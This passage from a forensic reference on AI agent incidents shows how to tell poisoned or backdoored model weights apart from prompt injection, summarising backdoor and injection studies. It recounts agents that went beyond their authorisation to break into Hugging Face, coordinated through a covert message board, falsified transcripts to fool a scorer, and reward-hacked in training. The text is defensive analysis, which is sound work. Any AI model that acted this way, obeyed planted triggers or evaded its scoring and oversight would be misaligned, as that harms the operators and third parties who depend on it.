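Poisoned examples need not contain an obvious string, so a second approach measures how much each example contributed to the action. During training, an example z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where L is the model's error on that example, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the size of the step. To a first approximation, this changes the error on another text x by

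−η ∇L(x) · ∇L(z)

Let x be the recorded context, with the email to the outside address treated as the correct answer. If the dot product is positive, training on z reduced the error on x and so made that email more likely.

Comparing every weight for every example would take too much storage, but there is a shortcut. In a layer that multiplies its input h by a weight matrix, the gradient for one token is g hᵀ, where g describes how the error depends on the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is

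(gₓ · g_z)(hₓ · h_z)

The developer therefore only has to store h, a representation of the text, and g, the gradient at the layer's output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is 8,192 numbers per token instead of about 16.8 million.

The two factors also explain the ranking. Suppose a poisoned email and a harmless invoice both resemble the incident, with hₓ · h_z = 0.9. If the poisoned email pushed the output towards the outside address, its gₓ · g_z might be 0.8, giving a score of 0.72. The harmless invoice trained the model to write to the manager, so its gₓ · g_z might be −0.1, giving a score of −0.09.

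The formula describes a single small step, but real training takes many steps whose effects interact. The best way to confirm a result would be to train again without the suspect examples, perhaps on a smaller model, and check whether the behaviour disappears. A search of the training data can't find a backdoor that someone created by editing the finished weights.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

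Such searches also have a mathematical limit. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power.

In one construction, the attacker adds a check for a digital signature to a classifier. If one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it works normally. An investigator who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who can read the model's internals might notice the check.

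The second construction is hidden even from an investigator who has the complete weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of network in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker chooses first-layer weights that contain a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from truly random weights is as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

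This second proof does not cover today's language models, because it requires the first layer to look random and training adjusts all their layers. The signature construction is more general, and a large network could in principle verify signatures. But an attacker who can only add poisoned documents to the training data would find it very hard to teach a model to do this. The backdoors researchers have planted in language models are much less exact, and many approximate triggers also activate them.

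The theorems apply to an investigator who has never seen the trigger. After an incident, the transcripts may contain it, and replaying the recorded input would then activate even a signature-based backdoor. For the invoice agent, the 23 complete contexts are therefore more useful than any general scan.

### Confirming a trigger and interpreting a failed search

Suppose the team finds that adding a meaningless project code makes the agent propose emailing a copy to the outside address for 38 of 100 invoices it had handled normally. Another code of the same length has no effect, and neither code affects models from other developers. If the address appears nowhere in the context, reading the code should not lead a clean model to send email there.

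The team can also examine what the code does inside the network. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models in which a trigger switches the language from English to French or German. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. For the invoice agent, a feature that appears only with the code would support the finding, but the evidence would be better if removing that feature stopped the copying.

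A search that finds no trigger is harder to interpret. Suppose the team thinks a backdoor's trigger is equally likely to be a fixed phrase or some other condition. Its scanner finds 88% of fixed-phrase triggers and 10% of the others, so it would miss 51% of all backdoors. If there is no backdoor, the scanner will almost always find nothing. A negative result therefore raises the odds in favour of prompt injection from 8 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

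A second scan of the same type adds little. If the first scan missed a backdoor, it is probably one that such scanners rarely find, so even if the two scanners' errors were independent, another negative result would raise the odds only to about 19 to 1. A search for a different kind of trigger would be more useful. Haselhorst and colleagues also warn that a clean result from their method doesn't prove that a backdoor is absent.

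A positive result changes the odds much more. If the search finds a convincing code in 49% of backdoored models and in one in a thousand clean models, finding one multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 490. The odds go from 8 to 1 in favour of injection to about 61 to 1 in favour of a backdoor.

The team still has to check whether the code was present during the incident. If it was in the agent's context for all 23 copied invoices and none of the other 389, it very probably caused the copying. If it was absent for all 23, something else caused the copying, but the model still has a backdoor that must be dealt with.

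## When altered weights and injected text act together

The four-cell result of 38, 0, 0, 0 is still ambiguous. The agent copied the invoice only when it had the served weights and read the line of white text, so the cause may be both the weights and the injection.

Altered weights and injected text can act together in three ways. The text may contain only a trigger, while the whole action is trained into the weights. The text may contain the instruction, while a backdoor makes the model obey it. Or poisoning may have made the model more likely to follow injected instructions in general.

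### The text contains only a trigger

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who can only post documents on the web could plant a backdoor in an agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it.

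One trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to put in something the agent reads, such as a chat message. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and such a path may occur in a user's own request. In the largest model, the path trigger produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the rare string did so on 10.5%. In single attempts, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%.

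Models trained without the poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger and did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. The path trigger also worked on paths absent from the poisoned documents, so an investigator who changed only part of a path might not deactivate the trigger.

All of the rare string's successes came from 10.5% of the prompts, where it worked about 17% of the time (1.8 / 10.5). An investigator should therefore replay the exact context of the incident, because a string that worked there may not work in a similar one.

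How often such an attack succeeds also depends on the harness, the program that passes text and tool calls between the model and its tools. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to make a harmful tool call when a trigger appeared in a tool result. The attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of trials, with almost no false triggers. With one model, it succeeded in 97% of trials in Claude Code, the harness used to produce the model's training examples, compared with 74% in Pi and 37% in Codex CLI.

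In another version, the backdoor also required a particular tool to be on the list that the harness shows the model. When the tool was listed, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger one. It never succeeded when the tool was missing or the harness was different. If the invoice agent's team replayed the incident with a shortened tool list, it might see no copies and wrongly conclude that the weights were sound.

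These models had learned to mention the trigger in their reasoning before making the harmful call. When Syros and colleagues left this step out of the training examples, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar code repositories fell to 1% or less. The team should therefore check any logged reasoning for mentions of odd strings, although a larger model might not need to mention the trigger before acting on it.

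### Triggers that the attacker doesn't have to inject

Text that completes a trigger can be harmless on its own. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained agents for a simulated web shop to buy the most expensive item when they encountered three triggers in a fixed order. The first was a rare word in the user's request, and the other two were ordinary text on the shop's own pages. The agents took the harmful action 95% to 100% of the time at each step with the full chain, and at most 4% of the time when part of the chain was missing.

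If an investigator removed one shop page from such an agent's context, the misconduct would stop, and the investigator might accuse the shop of planting an injection. Good performance on ordinary tasks doesn't rule out a backdoor either. One backdoored agent scored 0.68 on ordinary shopping tasks, compared with 0.38 before the backdoor training and 0.56 after training on clean examples alone.

A backdoored agent can also fetch the injected text itself. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack in which ordinary words in a user's question, such as the names of two programs used for live streaming, activate the backdoor. The agent then looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in what appears to be a search request.

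The server's reply influences the next turns of the conversation. For example, it might remark that connection speeds vary by region, which prompts the backdoored model to ask for the user's location. A filter might notice if the reply asked for the location directly. The reply can also contain the trigger words. The model repeats them in its answer, and they reactivate the backdoor later even if the user doesn't mention them again.

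A log of the second turn would contain manipulative text from outside, which the team could easily mistake for the start of the attack. The team would have to check the first turn to see that the agent had contacted the server before reading anything from it.

### The text contains the instruction

With the second arrangement, an attacker can poison the model first and choose the harmful action later. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models learned to carry out any instruction placed between two copies of a trigger.

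The experimenters then applied five defences. Three add warnings or reminders to the prompt. The other two, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model further to follow the user's instruction and ignore any in the data. In one test, the injected text told the model to output the address of a phishing site. The table gives the range across the three models:

| Defence | Most successful ordinary injection | Injection with the trigger |
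|---|---|---|
| None | 71–100% | 100% |
| Warnings or reminders in the prompt | 16–100% | 100% |
| StruQ | 7–39% | 96–100% |
| SecAlign | 0–0.4% | 98% |

The paper's title exaggerates slightly. When the injected task was to write an advertisement, SecAlign reduced the triggered attack's success rate to 50% on a Mistral model. When the task was to reveal a password in the system prompt, the triggered attack succeeded 63% of the time on that model with SecAlign, not much more than the 56% for the best ordinary injection. The attack also depended on poisoning enough of the data. With 0.1% poisoned, a Qwen model followed about 70% of triggered instructions in the phishing test, and StruQ cut this to about 7%.

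This arrangement can easily pass for an ordinary injection. The payload-origin argument points to the text because the text contains the address. If the team replaces the address, the copies go to the new one, as they would with an ordinary injection. To expose the backdoor, the team has to keep the instruction and remove the unusual words around it.

### The model follows injections more readily in general

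Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, added 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones used for alignment, the training meant to make a model helpful and safe. The poisoned examples trained the model to drop its original task and do an injected one, and they did not give it a fixed trigger. The researchers compared each poisoned model with the same model trained on the ordinary examples alone.

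The comparison covered 49 combinations of original and injected tasks. Llama 3 8B's score for following the injection and abandoning the original task, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.37 after clean training and 0.70 after poisoned training. Across four models and two datasets, the increase was between 0.06 and 0.33. The poisoned examples all used one style of injection, but Llama 3 also became more vulnerable to four other styles. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than three percentage points.

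An alarm from the backdoor detector BEAT is poor evidence that someone poisoned the weights. In one test, BEAT flagged 81% of injections in the most effective style even with the original, unpoisoned Llama model. It flagged 98% when the model had learned from poisoned preferences, but only 25% when the poison came through ordinary fine-tuning.

### Telling the arrangements apart

Each arrangement should leave a different pattern when the team edits the text and repeats the runs with a clean reference model:

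| Evidence | Text contains only a trigger | Backdoor makes the model obey the text | General weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the outside address | Usually the weights | The text | The text |
| Reference model given the same text | Has no instruction to follow | Obeys at its usual rate | Obeys less often |
| Different instruction beside the same unusual words | The old action continues | Follows the new instruction | Often follows the new instruction |
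| Unusual words removed, instruction kept | The action stops | Obedience falls to the usual rate | Obedience stays high |
| Unrelated injections | No general difference | No general difference | The served model follows more of them |

The susceptibility comparison in the last row is the best way to resolve the 38, 0, 0, 0 result. The team collects perhaps 200 injections that share no distinctive words with the white text and are written to trigger different actions. It inserts each one into an invoice that the agent handled normally, then runs both models on that invoice under the same conditions as the four-cell experiment.

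*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides material for such a collection. In the public competition it describes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. The researchers released the test environment and 95 successful attacks, which the team would have to adapt to invoices.

Here are two invented results, with one run per model for each injection:

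| Result | Only the served model obeys | Only the reference obeys | Both obey | Neither obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 10 | 108 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 8 | 185 |

If the two models were equally susceptible, the injections that worked on only one of them would split about evenly between the two. In result A, 80 of the 82 such injections worked on the served model, which chance can't explain. The served model is therefore more susceptible in general, and the white text may be an ordinary injection that benefits from this. Result B shows no general difference, so the 38 copies point to something specific about the white text.

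Even so, an ordinary injection can work on one model and not on another by chance. The team also noticed the white text only because it had worked on the served model, so its success there should not count as evidence of a trigger. The team still needs to explain why the text did not work on the reference model.

To judge how unusual that failure is, the team can look for unrelated injections that the served model follows about as often as it follows the white text. Suppose it finds 30, and the reference model fails to follow three of them even once in 100 runs. An ordinary injection would have about a 10% chance of failing completely on the reference model. If the white text contains a trigger that has no effect on the reference model, the chance is close to 100%, so the likelihood ratio is about 10 in favour of a trigger.

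The team can then place a harmless instruction beside the same unusual words, such as one to add the word "received" to the ledger entry. If the served model follows it and the reference model doesn't, the backdoor makes the model obey injected text. If the served model still writes to the outside address, even though that address is no longer in the context, the action comes from the weights.

### What remains uncertain

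The team made the invoice agent's reference by compressing the developer's release themselves, so a faithful served copy should behave almost identically. A difference of 38 to 0 already suggests that someone changed the weights, and the susceptibility comparison helps to show how.

A model from another developer is a much weaker reference, because susceptibility to injection varies widely between models even without deliberate poisoning. In the competition, attack success ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 95 published attacks worked on a Qwen model, but none worked on any of the closed models.

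Careless fine-tuning or an unannounced update could have caused general weakening, so it isn't proof of malice. A backdoored model can also be more susceptible in general, as Hughes and colleagues found for jailbreaks, so result A would not rule out a trigger.

The comparison could miss a small weakening. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, one model's score rose only from 0.40 to 0.46. If these were simple success rates from independent samples, a team would need about 1,060 injections per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would probably miss it with 200.

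Like the four-cell experiment, the susceptibility comparison cannot detect poison that was in the developer's pretraining data, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Both models contain the poison, so the comparison shows no difference.

### Repairing both parts

When both the weights and the text contributed, removing either one may stop the copying and make the repair look complete. If the team deletes only the email, the backdoored weights remain, and the next message containing the trigger can activate them. If the trigger is something like the file path, there may be no malicious text to delete, and banning every harmless text that could contain it would make the agent much less useful.

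If the team replaces only the weights, the email and any notes copied from it remain. A clean model will probably ignore text that contains just a trigger, but it may sometimes follow an instruction, and a later model may follow it more often. The team should therefore delete the stored text even if the replacement model ignored it in 100 runs.

Trying to clean the poisoned weights is riskier than replacing them. Chen and colleagues mixed the parameters of their backdoored models with those of clean ones, then fine-tuned the result on clean data. This reduced the triggered attack's success rate on Llama to zero in the phishing test, but in the advertising test the attack still worked 50% of the time on Llama and more than 90% of the time on the other two models. Clean training after the poisoning also failed to remove the backdoors in experiments by Hu's and Syros's teams.

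The invoice agent's team should keep outgoing mail to unknown addresses blocked while it installs trusted weights and removes the white text. It should test the trusted weights on a saved copy of the incident context that still contains the text. If the team tests only the cleaned mailbox, it won't learn whether the new model would have made the same mistake.

### Naming one cause

Someone in the firm will probably ask whether the model or the email was to blame. With results of 38, 0, 0, 0, either replacing the weights or deleting the text would have prevented every copy seen in the experiment. The two contributions can't be shares of a total, because each would be 100%. A Shapley calculation would give each of them 0.19, but it divides a joint effect equally, so it would not show that the volunteer and the sender of the email were equally at fault.

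The answer is less symmetrical when the reference model sometimes copies the invoice too. Suppose the results are 38, 0, 10, 0. Removing the text stops all the copying, so the text was necessary for practically every copy the served model sent. Replacing the weights reduces the copying from 38% to 10%, so the probability that the reference model would not have sent any given one of those copies is at least (0.38 − 0.10) / 0.38, or about 74%.

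Sometimes an attack would have caused the same harm without the poisoned weights. In the phishing test, the most successful ordinary injections worked every time on an undefended Qwen model, and so did the injections with the trigger. If an attacker had added the trigger to one of these ordinary injections, the model would have obeyed it even without the backdoor. The poisoned weights would still need replacing.

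People often single out one necessary condition as the cause because it was abnormal or because someone is responsible for it. If the trigger was a supplier's ordinary name, it makes sense to blame the altered weights, since the supplier did nothing wrong. If someone hid an instruction in an email and the model was only more obedient than usual, most people would blame the sender, although whoever weakened the model may share the responsibility. An incident report can avoid choosing one cause by giving the results for each combination: "The agent copied the invoice only when the served weights and the hidden line were both present. With either one replaced, it made no copies in 100 runs."

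## How the cause was established in real incidents

The invoice agent's team can copy its model, repeat the incident and replace one part at a time. Companies investigating real incidents have mostly relied on simpler evidence, such as a record of a recent change, symptoms that began soon after it, and a return to normal after they reversed the change.

### Changed instructions at xAI

xAI blamed changed instructions for all three of the Grok incidents mentioned earlier. In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its system prompt found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added the line on their own initiative. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt.

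In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. xAI blamed an update to the software around the language model and said the model was not the cause. Its engineers ablated the system prompt, removing and testing parts of it to find the lines responsible. They concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo extremist posts in the threads it was answering. Outside text therefore contributed, but the operator's instructions were the cause.

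All three incidents began suddenly and affected many users at once, so an outsider could easily have attributed them to a change in the weights. After the May incident, xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts. Anyone can read them, but this does not prove that the server is using the published text.

### Faults in the software around Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the company's serving software and denies that Anthropic ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

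| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Wrong server setting | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler bug, exposed by new code for choosing tokens | 25–26 August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

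The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August, not counting requests affected by the other two faults. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

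Uneven faults like this are hard to find from outside. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a customer who sends 100 independent test requests has a 45% chance of never reaching those servers (0.992 to the power of 100). The customer might then conclude that the complaints were unfounded.

For the compiler bug, Anthropic had something close to an exchange experiment. Its engineers wrote a short program that gave wrong results on Google's TPU chips and correct ones on an ordinary processor. Altered weights could not explain that difference. The bug was still hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

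Anthropic's regular tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults. *Model output quality* (2025), a page of public status notices, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes, and the company published its full explanation five days later.

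In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a second series of complaints to the agent's own software, specifically three changes to Claude Code and two related products. It reported that the API was unaffected. One change was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026). According to ice-ice-bear (2026), in *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem*, another change, a single line in the system prompt, lowered a test result by 3%.

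These changes altered the context but not the weights. The deletion bug would have been hard for users to spot, because their screens could still show the whole conversation after part of the model's earlier reasoning had been deleted from the context.

### Injected text in products

Prompt injection has also reached commercial products. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that the 31 companies mentioned earlier had planted text in AI assistants' memories. The companies put the text in links behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking a button sent the assistant a prepared request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

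The evidence was unusually easy to examine, because anyone could read the instruction in the link. But the link proves only that someone tried to influence the agent. To show that a planted note changed a later recommendation, an investigator would need to run an ablation, comparing the agent's recommendations with and without the note.

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection that needs no saved memory. A single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal internal data when the user later asked an ordinary question. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

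The researchers wrote the EchoLeak email themselves, so nobody had to infer the cause from its effects. The case shows that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but not how well a company would have recognised the same attack from its logs.

### Connecting the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company did not know which model the agent was using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

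The company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the safeguards of commercial models could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Running the model on its own hardware also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

OpenAI made the connection while investigating something else. On 19 July, its monitoring software raised an alert about activity in its research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and its records contained the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

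Neither company's records had been enough on their own. The match showed whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it did not explain why.

### Why investigators blamed the models' own conduct

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a specified vulnerability to retrieve a secret string from a program. OpenAI ran them without some of its usual safeguards, in an environment meant to isolate them. The agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared software server, and later used it to reach the internet.

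METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

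The agents' instructions permitted them to exploit only the specified vulnerability, and the agents knew that attacking Hugging Face went beyond this. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The reports' explanation of the attack involves no outside attacker. OpenAI attributes the attack to a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

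The evidence for the impossible tasks as a cause is strong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents with unsolved tasks may also have worked longer, which would have given them more time to find the board.

OpenAI also looked for the origin of the behaviour in training by reviewing the reasoning and actions from past training runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased as training went on. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program instead broke into the place where the program was stored and copied it. The agent received a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

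The tendency was therefore in the weights, but nobody had planted it. A checksum or backup would not have helped, because these were the weights OpenAI had trained. OpenAI instead stopped using the research model and the models derived from it.

Context also affected the agents' behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the system prompt and supporting software it uses in its products, which could reduce their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A better context can suppress a harmful tendency without removing it from the weights.

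The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI emphasises their search for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, around 60 seemed to have this as their main aim, while roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

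### When agents pass goals to each other

Agents that reached the board found requests and assignments from other agents. Wijk and colleagues note that they may have taken these for instructions. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. Over 90% of the agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack joined it. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

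Such a message can amount to a persistent, indirect prompt injection for the agent that reads it. But another copy of the same model usually wrote the message, so its text comes from the weights.

If an investigator replayed one agent's decision to join the attack with the messages removed, and the agent no longer joined, the four-cell experiment would point to injection. Deleting the messages would still be a poor fix, because other agents could write new ones.

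In a similar case, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the software server on 6 July, after an earlier break-in by its agents. The move erased the messages on the old board. OpenAI restarted its tests the next day, and by 8 July agents were leaving messages again by a different method. This accidental ablation suggests that the old messages were not necessary for the behaviour. It doesn't show whether the weights or the tasks caused it, because OpenAI kept using both.

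The agent that started the main board in July had no message telling it to do so. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same server and asked them for help. It did not know that some of them had started another board about five hours earlier. To find the origin of a goal that spreads through messages, an investigator has to trace them back to an agent that no message had prompted, and then replay that agent.

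Even this may not completely separate weights from context. The research model was trained when agents could already use an earlier board, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication. So a habit that began as text in one agent's context could end up in the weights of later agents.

### What the independent investigators could not test

Wijk and colleagues could not carry out the main experiment described in this reference because they could not run the research model. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible way to prevent further harm, but it also prevented the outside investigators from replaying the agents' decisions with a different context. OpenAI's report does not name the model used in its experiment with the product software, so the hundredfold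 reduction may not apply to the model that led the attack.

The shares of 95% and 5% can't replace swapping the weights, because they don't account for how many agents ran each model. If OpenAI had launched 19 times as many agents with the research model as with GPT-5.6 Sol, we would expect these shares even if the two models were equally dangerous. A comparison needs the number of agents launched with each model, on the same tasks and with the same time limits.

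The transcripts also needed checking, because some agents had learned to falsify the command results shown in them. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would read the transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contained such falsifications. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests like this, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

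Most transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the models involved. In one case, its analysis did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

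They spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions. None of the questions covered how the behaviour arose in training, so the reward-based explanation rests on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. The critical commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI's own report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, which makes OpenAI's interpretation harder to check.

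### Whether the attack altered public models

The attack also raised the question of whether someone could have poisoned models that others download. The agents gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could change its private source code. They proposed one change to a private code repository, but according to OpenAI, it was closed without being included in any release.

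Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). It described its container images (packaged copies of its software) and published packages as verified clean, which is a stronger claim. A company can report "no evidence of tampering" after searching its access logs, but that search would miss any change the logs did not record.

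Outsiders can check individual models without relying on either statement if they have the developer's signature or a digest recorded before 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face's servers began. Someone who first downloaded an unsigned model after the attack has to find an older copy or ask the developer.

An incident in OpenAI's own systems was closer to a supply-chain attack. Agents replaced a trusted software image in a cache with one they controlled, and a later test could have loaded it under the trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run had loaded it. The image contained software for a test, not a model's weights.

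### Why a lack of reported poisoning proves little

None of the incidents above was traced to poisoned or deliberately altered weights. The interns mentioned earlier did tamper with weights by corrupting a saved copy of a colleague's model, but they disrupted a training run, not a deployed agent.

A confirmed case of poisoned weights would need evidence that the weights were harmfully changed and that this change caused the agent's conduct. A company's statement that "the model was at fault" would not be enough.

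Even if nobody had ever published such a case, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred. A case becomes public only if someone notices the misconduct, suspects the weights, tests them and publishes the result. Suppose the chance of noticing is 50%, the chance of then testing the weights properly is 20%, and the chance of then publishing is 30%. Only 3% of cases would become public. If ten independent cases had occurred, there would still be about a 74% chance that none had become public.

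These percentages are invented, but poisoned weights are hard to document in practice. Customers of closed models cannot inspect the weights, and a routine update may replace a backdoored model before anyone examines it. A company may also keep a finding secret to protect its customers or its reputation. Injections are easier to document because the text is often still in an email or a link that an outsider can read.

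### Who held the evidence

In most of these cases, the company responsible for the product also held the evidence needed to explain its failure.

| Incident | Who held the main evidence | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, 2025 | xAI | Grok's posts and, after May, the published prompts |
| Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | Strange characters in answers, and whether they also appeared on other companies' platforms |
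| Claude Code, 2026 | Anthropic | Whether the same task went better through the API |
| Text planted in assistants' memories | Microsoft and anyone with a link | The instruction in the link |
| EchoLeak | Aim Security and Microsoft | The published description of the attack |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The published reports, and digests recorded before the attack |

Published accounts may also change as an investigation continues. OpenAI first described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as a pre-release model, and later as an internal prototype it had never intended to release. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections are useful because they show what each organisation knew at the time and why its account changed.

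*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what an incident report should contain, and what developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request. For the tests in this reference, those records would have to include the exact context and the weights the agent was running, because an investigator with only one of them cannot test both causes.

METR has proposed questions for independent investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The questions cover the models involved, the conditions of the incident, the safeguards in place and the agents' reasoning. Investigators would also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the planned fixes would address its causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

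These questions cover both the weights and the circumstances, but they don't test both. An investigator could do that by asking the developer to run the four-cell experiment. A developer that has locked a dangerous model away could run the experiment itself, with an outside observer present.
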